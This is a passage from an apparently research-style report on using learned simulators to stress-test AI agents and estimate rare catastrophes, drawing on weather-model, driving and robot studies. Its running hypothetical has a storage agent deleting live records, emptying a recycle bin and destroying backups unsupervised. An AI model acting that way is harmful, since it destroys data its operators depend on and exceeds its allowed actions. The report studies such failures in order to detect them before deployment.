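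For safety tests, the team generated pictures of scenes with added hazards. They kept only scenarios in which the danger depended on both the picture and the request, such as a request for "the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. The tests revealed potentially unsafe behaviour, and the team reproduced examples of it with a real robot. The evidence for those reproduced failures no longer depends on the simulator's accuracy. Safe behaviour in simulation is weaker evidence, because the video model may have misrepresented the hazard.

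### Events missing from the training data

Weather forecasting provides the clearest evidence of how simulators handle extreme events absent from their training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong cyclones from FourCastNet's training data and tested whether the model could still forecast the strongest ones. Their data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

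They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, in hectopascals (hPa), which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and below 970 hPa to Category 5. They trained five copies of the model on each of five training sets covering 1979 to 2015, then tested the copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Each copy ran 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions, so testing all five copies from one training set on all 20 storms took 5,100 forecasts.

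| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, all strong cyclones kept | About as good as with complete data |
| All samples with tropical pressure below 988 hPa removed, also a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Such samples removed only for the western Pacific | Many western Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
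| Such samples removed only for the North Atlantic | Many North Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

The random removal shows that having less data wasn't the cause. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the storm reached Category 5 in almost every forecast from the models trained on strong cyclones. In every forecast from the models trained without them, the storm weakened at first, and its pressure then stayed above 980 hPa for the full five days. These models predicted weakening even when a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data.

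The models' ordinary results did not reveal the problem. FourCastNet forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest cyclones about equally well whether or not its training data included strong cyclones. A tester who checked a simulator only on everyday runs could therefore miss a fault like this.

The last two rows of the table are a partial exception. A model that had seen strong cyclones in one ocean could forecast them in another, although usually less well than a model trained on everything. The two models did about equally well on three of the 13 western Pacific storms. Training on storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure didn't help, probably because those storms form differently. Forecasts of an extreme event appear to depend on whether the training data contain an event that works in the same way and is at least as strong, even if it happened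 somewhere else.

*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up study, supports that explanation. It examined forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the maximum for that area in the models' training data was 33 mm. Two of the three models tested, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. The training data included similar storms elsewhere with as much rain or more. The researchers found signs that the models had learned from those storms, but no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker ones.

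Models newer than FourCastNet have a related weakness. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi on local records for heat, cold and wind, including 162,751 heat records from 2020. Most of these models beat the leading physics-based model on ordinary temperatures, and all of them did on wind. On the records, the physics-based model was better at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap. The models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement between learned simulators is weak evidence that any of them is right.

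Those three models each give a single forecast, which tends toward an average. The latest models generate many possible futures instead. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, report that one of these, FGN, predicted cyclone locations better than the leading physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they compared from 2025. But FGN still underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium range. This may be partly because ERA5, which it was trained on, also underestimates the strongest cyclone winds.

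Better training data appear to help. WeatherNext Cyclones, trained on global weather data and a database of historical cyclones, forecasts both track and intensity better than the leading operational models. For cyclones from 2023 to 2025, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the model's forecasts were, on average, as accurate as other models' forecasts made at least a day later. This is consistent with the FourCastNet experiment, because the added database gave the model more examples of strong cyclones.

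The same reasoning applies when a language model simulates the storage system. The company may never have lost its customer records, but the model's training data probably include many accounts of other companies that lost theirs, so the model could represent such a loss fairly well. It is more likely to misrepresent a failure that depends on something specific to the company's software.

### Tails that are too thin

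A simulator can have extreme events in its training data and still generate them too rarely. Many generators start with random noise from a normal distribution, and a neural network, *g*, transforms the noise into an outcome. Suppose that the network has bounded stretch, which means that moving the noise by one unit never moves the outcome by more than *L* units. A standard result in probability theory then limits how often the outcome can be far above its average:

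$$P\big(g(Z) - E[g(Z)] \ge t\big) \le e^{-t^2/(2L^2)}$$

*Z* is the noise and *t* is the distance above the average. If *L* is 3, the chance of an outcome at least 15 units above average is at most about 4 in a million, and at least 30 units above, at most 2 × 10⁻²². In a power-law tail with an exponent of 3, doubling the distance divides the probability by only eight. The generator's tail must therefore become too thin at some distance, however much data the developers use.

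That point may lie beyond the range a tester cares about, because a large network can have a very large *L* and so imitate a thick tail over that whole range. But training does little to make the network match the tail. If an event happens once in a million runs, a training set of 10,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of including an example.

This bound doesn't apply directly to language models, because they choose from a list of possible next words. But developers often lower the temperature, a setting that can have a similar effect by making likely words even more likely. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares each word's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one word determines whether a simulated backup tool reports an error, and the model gives the error a probability of 1%. At this setting, the error appears about once in 9,800 runs instead of once in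 100. Two such errors, if independent, would occur together about once in 96 million runs instead of once in 10,000.

### Which quantities become extreme together

Developers can thicken a generator's tails by starting from heavy-tailed noise instead of normally distributed noise. But a catastrophe often requires several things to go wrong at once, and a generator that produces each extreme at the right rate can still produce them together far too often or far too rarely.

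In August 2026, Gupta and Deo proved in *Simulating Stress Laws under Extremal Dependence* exactly what a generator has to preserve. They assume that the risk factors, *X*, have heavy tails that follow a power law. For any set of combinations *A* that excludes the neighbourhood of zero and has a well-behaved boundary:

$$t^{s}\,P(X/t \in A) \to \nu(A) \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The exponent *s* sets how quickly the tail thins. Moving the set *A* twice as far out divides its probability by about 2ˢ. The limit *ν*, called the limiting tail measure, combines the power law, which describes how extreme the factors become, with a distribution of directions, which describes which factors become extreme together.

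The losses also have to grow in proportion to the factors when the factors are large. Now let *X̃* be the generator's version of the factors, and let *L*₁, …, *L*_K be the losses of different firms or parts of a system. The generator gets rare joint losses right to first order if:

$$\frac{P(L_1(\tilde X) \ge c_1u, \ldots, L_K(\tilde X) \ge c_Ku)}{P(L_1(X) \ge c_1u, \ldots, L_K(X) \ge c_Ku)} \to 1 \quad \text{as } u \to \infty$$

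The constants *c*₁, …, *c*_K allow a different threshold for each loss. By the theorem, this holds for every suitable set of losses if the generator has the correct limiting tail measure. If the generator has a different tail measure, there is some joint loss whose probability it gets wrong, however far into the tail the analyst goes.

For example, suppose each of two factors exceeds a high level *u* with probability 1/*u*², and when one exceeds it, the other also does 30% of the time. At *u* = 10, both exceed the level with probability 0.003. A generator that models each factor's tail correctly but treats the factors as independent gives 0.0001, which is 30 times too low. At *u* = 100, its estimate is 3,000 times too low.

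Checking factors in pairs isn't enough either. Suppose each of three faults is present in half of the most severe runs, and each pair occurs together in a quarter of them. All three might occur together in a quarter of the most severe runs, or in none. Gupta and Deo give a similar example with two reinsurance networks, which match on every factor and every pair but have very different chances of system-wide distress.

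Their own generator, SSGEN, learns the directions from data and imposes the power law by formula:

1. Measure the overall size of each observation and keep those above a fairly high threshold, such as the largest 10%.
2. Divide each of these by its size, which leaves only its direction, and train a generative model on the directions.
3. Estimate the exponent *s* from the sizes.
4. To generate an extreme event, draw a direction from the model and a size from the power law, and multiply them.

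The neural network only has to learn directions, which are bounded, so it never has to turn normally distributed noise into a thick-tailed distribution. The method also assumes that the directions of moderately extreme events are a good guide to those of much more extreme ones.

Gupta and Deo tested SSGEN on an invented network of 20 reinsurance firms with 10 sources of loss. They used it to estimate, from 1,000 observations, 100 of them above the threshold, how large the firms' losses would be when all 20 were in distress, an event with a probability of 1 in 200. For a high percentile of these losses, SSGEN's median error for the worst-estimated firm was about 15%, compared with about 25% using the few observed cases directly and 47% using a standard heavy-tailed model. In a smaller network, SSGEN also came closer to the most plausible scenario in a reverse stress test, although its advantage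 shrank when the event became rarer. The data in these tests satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so the results don't show how SSGEN performs when those assumptions fail.

### How far the theorem applies to AI agents

Several of the assumptions are doubtful for an agent. The factors have to be quantities that can grow without limit, such as the number of files or the hours without supervision, but a mislabelled folder or a planted instruction is either present or absent. The factors' tails must also follow power laws with the same exponent. The storage agent's features follow bell curves on logarithmic scales, so on ordinary scales their tails are thicker than a bell curve's but eventually thinner than any power law's.

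The assumption about losses is also a problem. Doubling the number of files might double the damage up to a point, but the agent can't delete more copies than exist. Its behaviour may also change suddenly at some level of load, and then moderately extreme runs would predict the worst ones poorly.

The theorem may be more useful for modelling the agent's surroundings. If the sizes of clean-up jobs, the lengths of outages and the delays before staff respond follow power laws, SSGEN could generate extreme combinations of them, and the tester could run the real agent under each combination. Even where the theorem doesn't apply, it makes sense to check whether the simulator gets right which problems occur together, as well as how often each occurs.

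Simulators can also capture how variables relate to each other but get their magnitudes wrong. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and the operational version of GenCast produced cyclone winds that were too weak, but reproduced the relationship between wind and pressure once the researchers had corrected for differences in each quantity separately.

### Impossible events

A learned simulator reproduces patterns in recordings, but training doesn't guarantee that it follows the rules that produced those patterns. According to Wang and colleagues, objects in world models appear or vanish without cause, collisions violate physics, and the same action can have different visible effects at different times. Some violations are harder to see. In a real cyclone, the winds and the pressure around the centre balance each other. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts lost this balance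 within about 200 km of the centre, even in the version that forecast the strongest storms well.

Romei de Socio, Pozzato and Merlo (2026), in *Learning and Structurally Validating Simulation Scenario Continuations in Dynamic Graph Systems*, measured how often such violations occur. They wrote two conventional simulators of systems whose parts depend on one another, such as power, communications, data processing and the service they support. The simpler system had nine parts and 16 connections, and the more complex one had 15 and 37. They trained a generative model on 3,000 histories from each. The model received eight steps of a history and generated the next 16, and a separate program checked whether each continuation obeyed the system's rules.

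The share of invalid continuations rose from 0.3% in the simpler system to 15.6% in the more complex one. Almost all of them broke dependency rules, for example by showing a service working better than the parts it relied on would allow. Violations of the timing rules and the minimum-condition rules were each below 0.04%. Each part's behavior could therefore be plausible on its own even when the combination was impossible.

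The conventional simulators also had violation rates of 3.0% and 5.1%, because the researchers had deliberately let them break some rules. The learned model produced about three times as many violations as its source in the complex system, but only a tenth as many in the simple one. The low rate in the simple system isn't necessarily a success, because the model may have smoothed away rare behaviour that was present in its training data. The study can't show how quickly violations increase with complexity, because it covered only two systems, which also differed in some other settings.

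Discarding the invalid continuations from the complex system left 84.4% of the total but hardly improved the model's estimates of how often the service would reach a high level. A simulator's continuations can therefore satisfy every rule even when its probabilities are wrong.

Even a small share of impossible runs can distort a rare-event estimate. The storage agent's true rate of catastrophe is 0.078%. If 15.6% of simulated runs were impossible and only one in 100 of those looked like a catastrophe, they would add 0.156 percentage points to the estimate, twice the true rate. Impossible runs can also hide catastrophes. A language model simulating the storage system might restore files from a backup that the agent deleted an hour earlier, and the run would then count as safe.

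### Errors that grow over a long run

Because a learned simulator feeds its predictions back into itself, each step begins with the errors of the previous one. Suppose that every step adds an error of size *ε* and that existing errors grow by a fraction *a*. After *n* steps, the total error is:

$$e_n = \varepsilon\,\frac{(1+a)^n - 1}{a}$$

If each step adds an error of 0.1% and existing errors grow by 5% per step, the total error is about 1.3% after 10 steps, 21% after 50 and 261% after 100. If existing errors instead shrink by 5% per step, as they might in a system that tends to return to normal, the total never exceeds 2%. A simulator can therefore be very accurate one step ahead and still be unreliable over a long run. Errors often grow faster as the run continues, because the simulated state becomes less like anything in the training data.

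Waymo acknowledges that stable quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations and has built a more efficient version of its model for them. Sun and colleagues had to add random noise to FourCastNet's training inputs to keep all its forecasts stable.

When a language model simulates a tool, counting contradictions is often more useful than measuring percentage error. If each response has a 1% chance of contradicting an earlier one, a run of 200 responses has an 87% chance of containing at least one contradiction. In expert A's scenario, the deletion goes unnoticed for 64 hours, so the simulator's responses have to stay consistent all weekend about which files the agent deleted and when the recycle bin will empty.

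A learned simulator's errors can make outcomes look milder as well as more disastrous. The FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones understated the danger of these storms by predicting strengths closer to those in their training data.

### When a search finds the simulator's mistakes

A backward search makes all these faults more serious, because it looks for the conditions in which the simulator shows a catastrophe, whether or not the simulator is right. Suppose only one of 10,000 possible sets of conditions would really lead to catastrophe. The simulator gets that one right but wrongly shows a catastrophe for one in 1,000 of the others. It is correct for 99.9% of the sets, yet a thorough search would return 11 catastrophes, 10 of them false.

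Ranking the results by plausibility may not help. If the real catastrophe needs a combination of faults that occurs once in 20,000 runs, and one of the simulator's mistakes appears in conditions that occur once in 1,000, the false route that the mistake creates will rank above the real one.

In the cyclone experiment, a few forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. Anyone who searched those models for a route to a Category 5 cyclone would have found only these numerical failures.

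Gupta and Deo describe a similar problem in theory. A generator can have the correct limiting tail measure and still be unsuitable for a reverse stress test, because its probability density may have narrow peaks far out in the tail. These peaks contain too little probability to have much effect on any estimate, but a search for the most plausible catastrophe maximizes density, so it can select one of them. The generator therefore also has to reproduce the density in the tail, without such peaks. SSGEN meets this condition under their assumptions.

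When a search finds an extreme event in a learned simulator, it can be hard to tell whether the event is physically possible or a model error. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a weather model that lets a program calculate how small changes to the starting conditions affect the result. They made such changes to a simulation of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until the storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The new storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The real atmosphere may be able to produce this storm, which would make it valuable for emergency planning. But the search would return it just as readily if only the model could produce it, so the result needs confirmation from another model.

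Limiting what the search can control, as in the ship tests, reduces the risk. In *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation*, Mondelli, Li and colleagues (2025) let a search choose only another car's destination, and a learned traffic simulator called ProSim generated the driving. The table shows how often a self-driving program collided with the other car when the search or random sampling chose 75 destinations.

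| Other car's starting position | Random destinations | Destinations chosen by the search |
|---|---|---|
| In front | 0% | 16% |
| Front right | 12% | 35% |
| Behind | 3% | 21% |

Many of the collisions happened because the self-driving program assumed that other cars would keep their speed and stay in their lane, so it could hit a car that braked. A tester can check that explanation without relying on ProSim. As in the aircraft tests, the percentages aren't accident rates.

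Starting a learned simulator from an expert's scenario can also go wrong because the tester may be unable to set the simulator's internal state. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes models trained on the board game Othello and on a simple world of moving discs. The positions of the pieces or discs could be read from every model's internal numbers. But in the disc world, changing those numbers to match new positions didn't reliably change what the model predicted next, although a separately trained method of setting the state worked. A tester who sets a simulator's internal state to "the backup is empty" should therefore check that later responses are consistent with an empty backup.

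A search can also find nothing because the simulator can't produce the catastrophe, just as a search over house prices and unemployment can't find fraud. Mondelli and colleagues note that their method leaves out drivers who are drunk, distracted or panicking, and that simulators trained on traffic data are poor at generating behaviour outside those data. They suggest combining learned simulators with explicit models of human behaviour.

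## Checking and correcting a learned simulator

A learned simulator has no written rules that engineers can check against physics or measurements. In July, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argued in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that developers should therefore have to show that a world model is fit for evaluating an AI system before anyone counts the results as evidence of safety.

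### When a simulator's verdict should count

The main concern is a gap in the training data. A world model learns what follows an action only if someone took that action in the recordings. Suppose the storage company trains a simulator on five years of logs from a careful administrator who never emptied the recycle bin by hand. The simulator may reproduce that administrator's working days very well. But if the storage agent empties the bin, the simulator has no recorded example on which to base its prediction, and its output doesn't mark the prediction as a guess.

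Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, and a simulator has to meet each level before it can reach the next:

| Level | What developers have to show | What a tester can then conclude |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The simulated world looks realistic and stays stable | Nothing about the system under test |
| L1 | Different actions lead to correspondingly different results | The simulator responds to actions, though perhaps wrongly |
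| L2 | Responses match reality under declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and the simulator rejects other inputs | Verdicts are valid within those limits |
| L3 | A method for telling the simulator's failures from those of the system under test | Failures at or beyond the limits have a known source |
| L4 | Simulated and real results correlate within the limits | Verdicts within the limits count as evidence of safety |

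They tested the lower levels on two models that generate driving video, Vista and Epona. Each of 400 clips came with a commanded manoeuvre, such as a left curve, and a separate program worked out what the car in the generated video did.

| Measure | Vista (2024) | Epona (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| Videos showing the commanded manoeuvre (12.5% by chance) | 33% | 54% |
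| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time with an average error under half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista's video looked more realistic, but Epona followed commands better, so a tester who chose by appearance would have picked the worse simulator. A comparison of two models shows that rankings by realism and by command-following can differ, but not how often they do. Oefinger and colleagues compared each video with the command instead of a real car's motion, so their results don't establish that either model is valid at L2. They also didn't test whether the models could reject unfamiliar inputs, and they collected no evidence for L3 or L4.

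The backward search in reverse stress testing looks for unusual conditions, and a simulator that met L2 would reject many of them. The rejections would still be useful, because the tester could try those conditions on the real software.

L4 may also require too little. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran five robot control programs in seven world models and in a conventional simulator that served as the reference. In the best model, the programs' success rates had an average correlation of 0.60 with those in the reference, but the correlation for how often they failed at each stage of a task was only 0.05. Between two runs of the reference, these correlations were 0.94 and 0.90, so chance doesn't explain the difference. A simulator can therefore be fairly good at predicting which programs fail more often and still be wrong about how they fail, which is the information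 a reverse stress test requires. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends checking scores, rankings and types of failure, and recalibrating whenever the evaluator changes.

### Withholding extreme events

The FourCastNet experiment, in which researchers removed strong cyclones from the training data, can also be used as a practical check. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* and got a more encouraging result. Their model, StormGen, generates hourly rainfall over southeast Texas from a storm's first hours and a description of the kind of storm the user wants.

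The researchers removed the 96 storm records with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. The trained model then generated 32 versions of each missing storm. For a typical storm, about 11 of the 32 came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak. For Harvey, the model received a single hour of rainfall and generated 64 versions that lasted between 32 and 96 hours. The available record of the real storm covers 71 hours.

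The two experiments are consistent because they tested different abilities. FourCastNet had to predict from the starting conditions that a storm would intensify, while StormGen was instructed to generate an extreme storm but wasn't given the missing storm's duration or intensity. The test shows that StormGen can produce storms beyond its training data on request, but not how often it would produce them without that instruction. For this reason, Tsao and colleagues say that generated storms should count as scenarios, not as additional years of records.

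The storage company could leave its ten worst outages out of the training logs and check whether the simulator can predict the rest of each one from its first hour. If it can't, the tester has good reason to distrust its predictions about worse outages. If it can, that is evidence only about outages of similar severity, because the company has no worse ones to test it on. This check is harder to apply to a language model, whose training data may include published accounts of the same outages, so an outage that happened after training ended is a fairer test.

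### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the tester starts the simulator from a recorded state, feeds in the recorded actions, and compares the results with the record. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) did this for a learned driving simulator with 512 recorded trajectories. The predictions were close to the record at first but drifted from it later. The simulator also predicted too many severe failures, such as collisions and cars leaving the road. The weather models in the previous section made the opposite error, so testers can't just add a safety margin on the assumption that a learned simulator understates danger.

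Replays can detect contradictions and wrong timing, especially if the tester compares whole trajectories, for instance with path signatures, as well as end states. They can't show how the simulator responds to actions that nobody took. If the storage agent deleted a folder without opening it in a past incident, the record doesn't include what it would have seen inside. (The UK AI Security Institute's replays of the July incident served another purpose, since they tested the AI model and not the simulator.)

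### Comparing several simulators

Developers can train several simulators separately and run the same conditions in each. If the results conflict, at least one simulator is wrong. Agreement is less informative because the simulators may share errors, as the weather models did.

WorldFailBench shows how common such errors can be. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenes where a control program's success rate differed sharply in the reference simulator. They tested seven world models on each pair, and in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%) the model understated the difference. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that the rate would rise, so a majority vote would have been wrong. One predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

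Testers can also have a simulator report its confidence in each prediction, but the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cautions that confidence can be accurate on average and still be wrong for rare hazards or for the plans a planner selects. The same warning applies to a backward search, which selects runs because they look catastrophic.

### Testing runs against physical and logical rules

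A program can check every generated run for events that the rules of the system forbid. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, did this in October for a model trained on about 44,600 real highway manoeuvres. One of their limits concerns the grip of tyres on dry asphalt:

$$\frac{\sqrt{a_x^2 + a_y^2}}{g} \le 0.8$$

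Here *a*ₓ and *a*ᵧ are the car's forward and sideways acceleration, and *g* is gravitational acceleration. Other limits include a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² and a sideways jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 5 m/s³. Real drivers exceed some of these limits too, so Mammen and colleagues compared the generated manoeuvres with the training data instead of expecting every manoeuvre to stay within the limits.

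For five of the six kinds of manoeuvre, the pass rates were within about five percentage points of those in the training data. The exception was the leftward cut-through, in which a car crosses several lanes in one movement. Its pass rate fell from 84.3% to 74.5%, mainly because the share that met the jerk limit fell from 98.3% to 76.6%. The training data contain few cut-throughs, so the model had little to learn from.

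A car can't exceed the grip of its tyres, but a driver who swerves to avoid a crash may well exceed an acceleration of 3 m/s², which is only a limit for comfortable driving. A tester who discarded every run above that limit would lose some of the emergencies that a reverse stress test is meant to find.

For the storage agent, the rules could be that nobody can read a permanently deleted file, that the recycle bin keeps files for 48 hours unless someone empties it, and that the number of copies rises only after a copy command. These checks take little compute and catch impossible runs, but they don't detect when the simulator assigns the wrong probabilities to possible ones.

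### Repeating a failure somewhere more faithful

The most direct way to check a simulated failure is to try to reproduce it in a better simulator or in reality. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) developed an early, efficient method for this in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing and the Backward Algorithm*. They first used adaptive stress testing in a low-compute simulator to find a crash in which a car hit a pedestrian at a crossing. They then searched for a similar crash in a more faithful simulator.

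The second search began shortly before the original crash, when only a few steps remained and a collision was easy to find. After finding one, it moved the starting point earlier and searched again, until it reached the beginning of the run. The search could depart from the original path, so the crash it found didn't have to match the original exactly. If it moved the starting point back five times in a row without finding a collision, it rejected the original crash as an error of the low-fidelity simulator.

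In four comparisons, this method needed 4.7% to 44% as many steps in the faithful simulator as a direct search. The largest saving came when the faithful simulator modelled the car's laser sensor in detail, with the method taking 6,330 steps and a direct search taking 135,000. The less faithful simulator ran for another 100,000 steps, so the method saves computing time only if those steps run very quickly. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method could miss failures with no close counterpart in the less faithful simulator.

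For the storage agent, the most faithful setting short of real use is a disposable copy of the company's storage system, filled with invented records. The tester can mislabel a folder, break the backup tool and leave the agent running over a weekend. If the agent destroys the records, the failure is real even if the simulator is flawed. If it doesn't, the tester should try again, because the agent's choices vary. If a route leads to catastrophe half the time, the chance that ten repeats are all harmless is about 1 in 1,000.

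### Correcting an estimate with real runs

A few real runs can also correct a rate estimated in simulation, through a method called prediction-powered inference. The tester pairs each real run with a simulated run under the same conditions and uses the average difference between them to estimate the simulator's bias:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

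The first term is the average result of *N* additional simulated runs. In the second, *Y*ᵢ is the result of a real run and *f*ᵢ is the result of the simulated run paired with it. A result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the company wants to know how often the storage agent deletes a live file by mistake, which is a much milder event than a catastrophe. The mistake occurs in 13% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester also makes 200 runs on the disposable copy and repeats each one in the simulator:

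| | Mistake in simulation | No mistake in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake in reality | 14 | 2 |
| No mistake in reality | 10 | 174 |

In these pairs, the simulator shows 24 mistakes and the real system shows 16, so the simulator's rate is 4 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate is 13 − 4 = 9%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 200 real runs alone would give 8%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The tester would need about 240 real runs to match the precision of the corrected estimate without the simulator.

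Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, found savings of a similar size with a robot arm that picked up toy kitchen items. In two experiments, the paired results had correlations of 0.72 and 0.59, and the method reduced the number of real runs needed by more than 20%. In a third, the correlation was close to zero and simulation didn't help. Extra simulated runs stopped helping after a point, because the precision of the correction depends on the number of real runs.

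This dependence on real runs makes the method unreliable for rare catastrophes. The storage agent's true catastrophe rate is 0.078%, so 200 real runs have an 86% chance of including none. Suppose the simulator shows two catastrophes in 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.02%. If neither the 200 real runs nor the simulated runs paired with them include a catastrophe, every pair agrees and the estimated bias is zero. The corrected rate is then still 0.02%, about a quarter of the true rate. The usual margin-of-error formula gives an upper limit of about 0.05%, which is below the true rate.

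By the rule of three, 200 real runs without a catastrophe are consistent with any catastrophe rate up to about 1.5%. Badithela and colleagues calculate their intervals with a method that remains valid for small samples, so the interval would not be falsely narrow, but it would still be too wide to tell a safe agent from a dangerous one.

Testers can get more from their real runs by choosing conditions that look dangerous in simulation. Suppose that, in the simulator, the agent always destroys the records when a failed backup, a mislabelled folder and an unsupervised weekend coincide, which happens in one run in 20,000. The tester recreates these conditions 100 times on the disposable copy, and the agent destroys the records 40 times. The estimated probability of a catastrophe by this route falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000. The 100 runs correct the estimate substantially, but only for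 a route already found in simulation.

A tester who only wants to choose between two versions of an agent may need to correct the simulator less. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) examines how errors that affect both versions can cancel when the versions are compared. If the simulator adds 4 percentage points to each version's failure rate, the safer version still ranks first. The errors may not cancel if the new version takes actions that the old one never took. The paper's procedure therefore uses simulated runs to decide which comparisons to make first, but rules out a version only using real results.

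### Retraining the simulator

Developers can also try to correct the simulator itself. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that existing robot world models sometimes showed a robot completing a task after it had failed to grasp the object. Additional training on counterfactual actions, which differ from the recorded ones, helped cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

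Such repairs may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), retraining raised the share of failures that a model detected from 53% to 70%, with false alarms held at 10%, but the runs used to measure this were also in the training data. On a coffee-mug task that was absent from the initial set of counterfactual examples, the model became more sensitive to altered actions, but the researchers didn't verify that it detected failures. Developers who retrain a simulator on past incidents also need to test it on incidents that weren't in the training data.

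### Keeping hand-written rules where data are thin

A hybrid simulator combines hand-written rules with learned parts. In the storage example, ordinary code could keep the list of files and empty the recycle bin on schedule, while a language model simulated the staff who write instructions and respond to alerts. A deleted backup could then never reappear by mistake, but the simulated staff might still behave unrealistically.

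*G-Sim* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a simulator's rules as computer code, based on a description of a system such as an epidemic or a hospital. Another program fits the numbers in the code, such as the infection rate, to real data. The language model then receives a summary of the remaining errors and revises the code.

The table compares the better of G-Sim's two versions with the best purely learned model on three systems. The figures measure the distance between simulated and true outcomes, so lower is better.

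| System | G-Sim | Best purely learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 0.35 | 3.30 |
| Supply chain | 1.22 | 2.29 |
| Hospital beds | 5.24 | 199 |

The supply-chain difference is within the margin of error, but the other two are large. G-Sim also predicted how lockdowns would delay and reduce the peak of infections, although its training data contained no lockdowns. The researchers could lower the infection rate to simulate a lockdown because it is a separate number in the code. The purely learned models had no such number.

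These results may overstate how well the method works, because the "true" systems were hand-written simulators based on well-known models that were probably in the language model's training data. A company's own storage software would be much less familiar. Holt and colleagues also warn that G-Sim's uncertainty estimates assume that the structure of the code is correct. If the code leaves out the agent's ability to empty the recycle bin, fitting won't add it, and the margin of error won't reflect the omission.

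### What evaluators should disclose

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, January 2026) proposes MAP-AI, a framework that judges an AI system by the distribution of outcomes its actions produce in simulation. Evaluators who use it must disclose how the simulator works, what it simplifies, what data they calibrated it against and how, how much the results change with its main settings, and its known failure modes. They must also state the mix of conditions behind every reported rate.

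Duffey's example shows why the settings matter. An invented environment starts normal and has a 2% chance of turning permanently bad at each of 20 steps. A cautious decision rule exceeds a loss limit in about 2% of runs, and a bolder rule with nearly the same average result exceeds it in 7.8%. If the chance per step were 4%, the same calculation would give about 4% and 15%. A company that tolerated exceeding the limit in 3% of runs would accept the cautious rule under the first assumption and reject it under the second, so it would need to know what evidence supports the 2% chance per step.

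Duffey recommends treating the results as bounds under stated assumptions when calibration is weak. This may be too generous, because a learned simulator can err in either direction. Testers should call a rate an upper bound only if they have evidence that the simulator doesn't understate the danger under the conditions in question.

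## What a covered or uncovered scenario shows

Suppose the tester records 10,000 runs of the storage agent, and none comes near expert B's scenario, in which the agent deletes ten million copies and empties the recycle bin. The agent may lack the ability or the tendency to do this. It may also do it too rarely to show up in 10,000 runs, or the simulator may have no command for emptying the bin. The features could also be wrong. If the program counts an automatic alert as a person learning of the deletion, it will record almost no delay before discovery, and a real catastrophe would fall outside the scenario region.

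Only the first explanation is reassuring. To tell them apart, it makes sense to start with the cheapest checks:

1. Write a short script that deletes the records and empties the bin, and run it in the simulator in place of the agent. If the records survive, the simulator can't represent the catastrophe, and the 10,000 runs are no evidence about it.
2. Compute the features of the scripted run. If it lands outside the region, the tester can correct the program and rescore the recorded runs without repeating them.
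3. Work out how rare a catastrophe the runs could have missed. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean runs are consistent with any rate up to about 3 in 10,000. For rarer events, the tester needs a backward search, importance sampling or splitting.
4. Look for the reason why the agent doesn't do it.

The fourth check matters because some reasons are much more dependable than others. If the agent has no permission to empty the bin and no way to obtain it, it cannot bring about the scenario as long as that stays true. If it has the permission but does not use it, rewording the request might change its behaviour, as Angell and colleagues' results for paraphrased requests suggest.

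### How much a clean result lowers the risk

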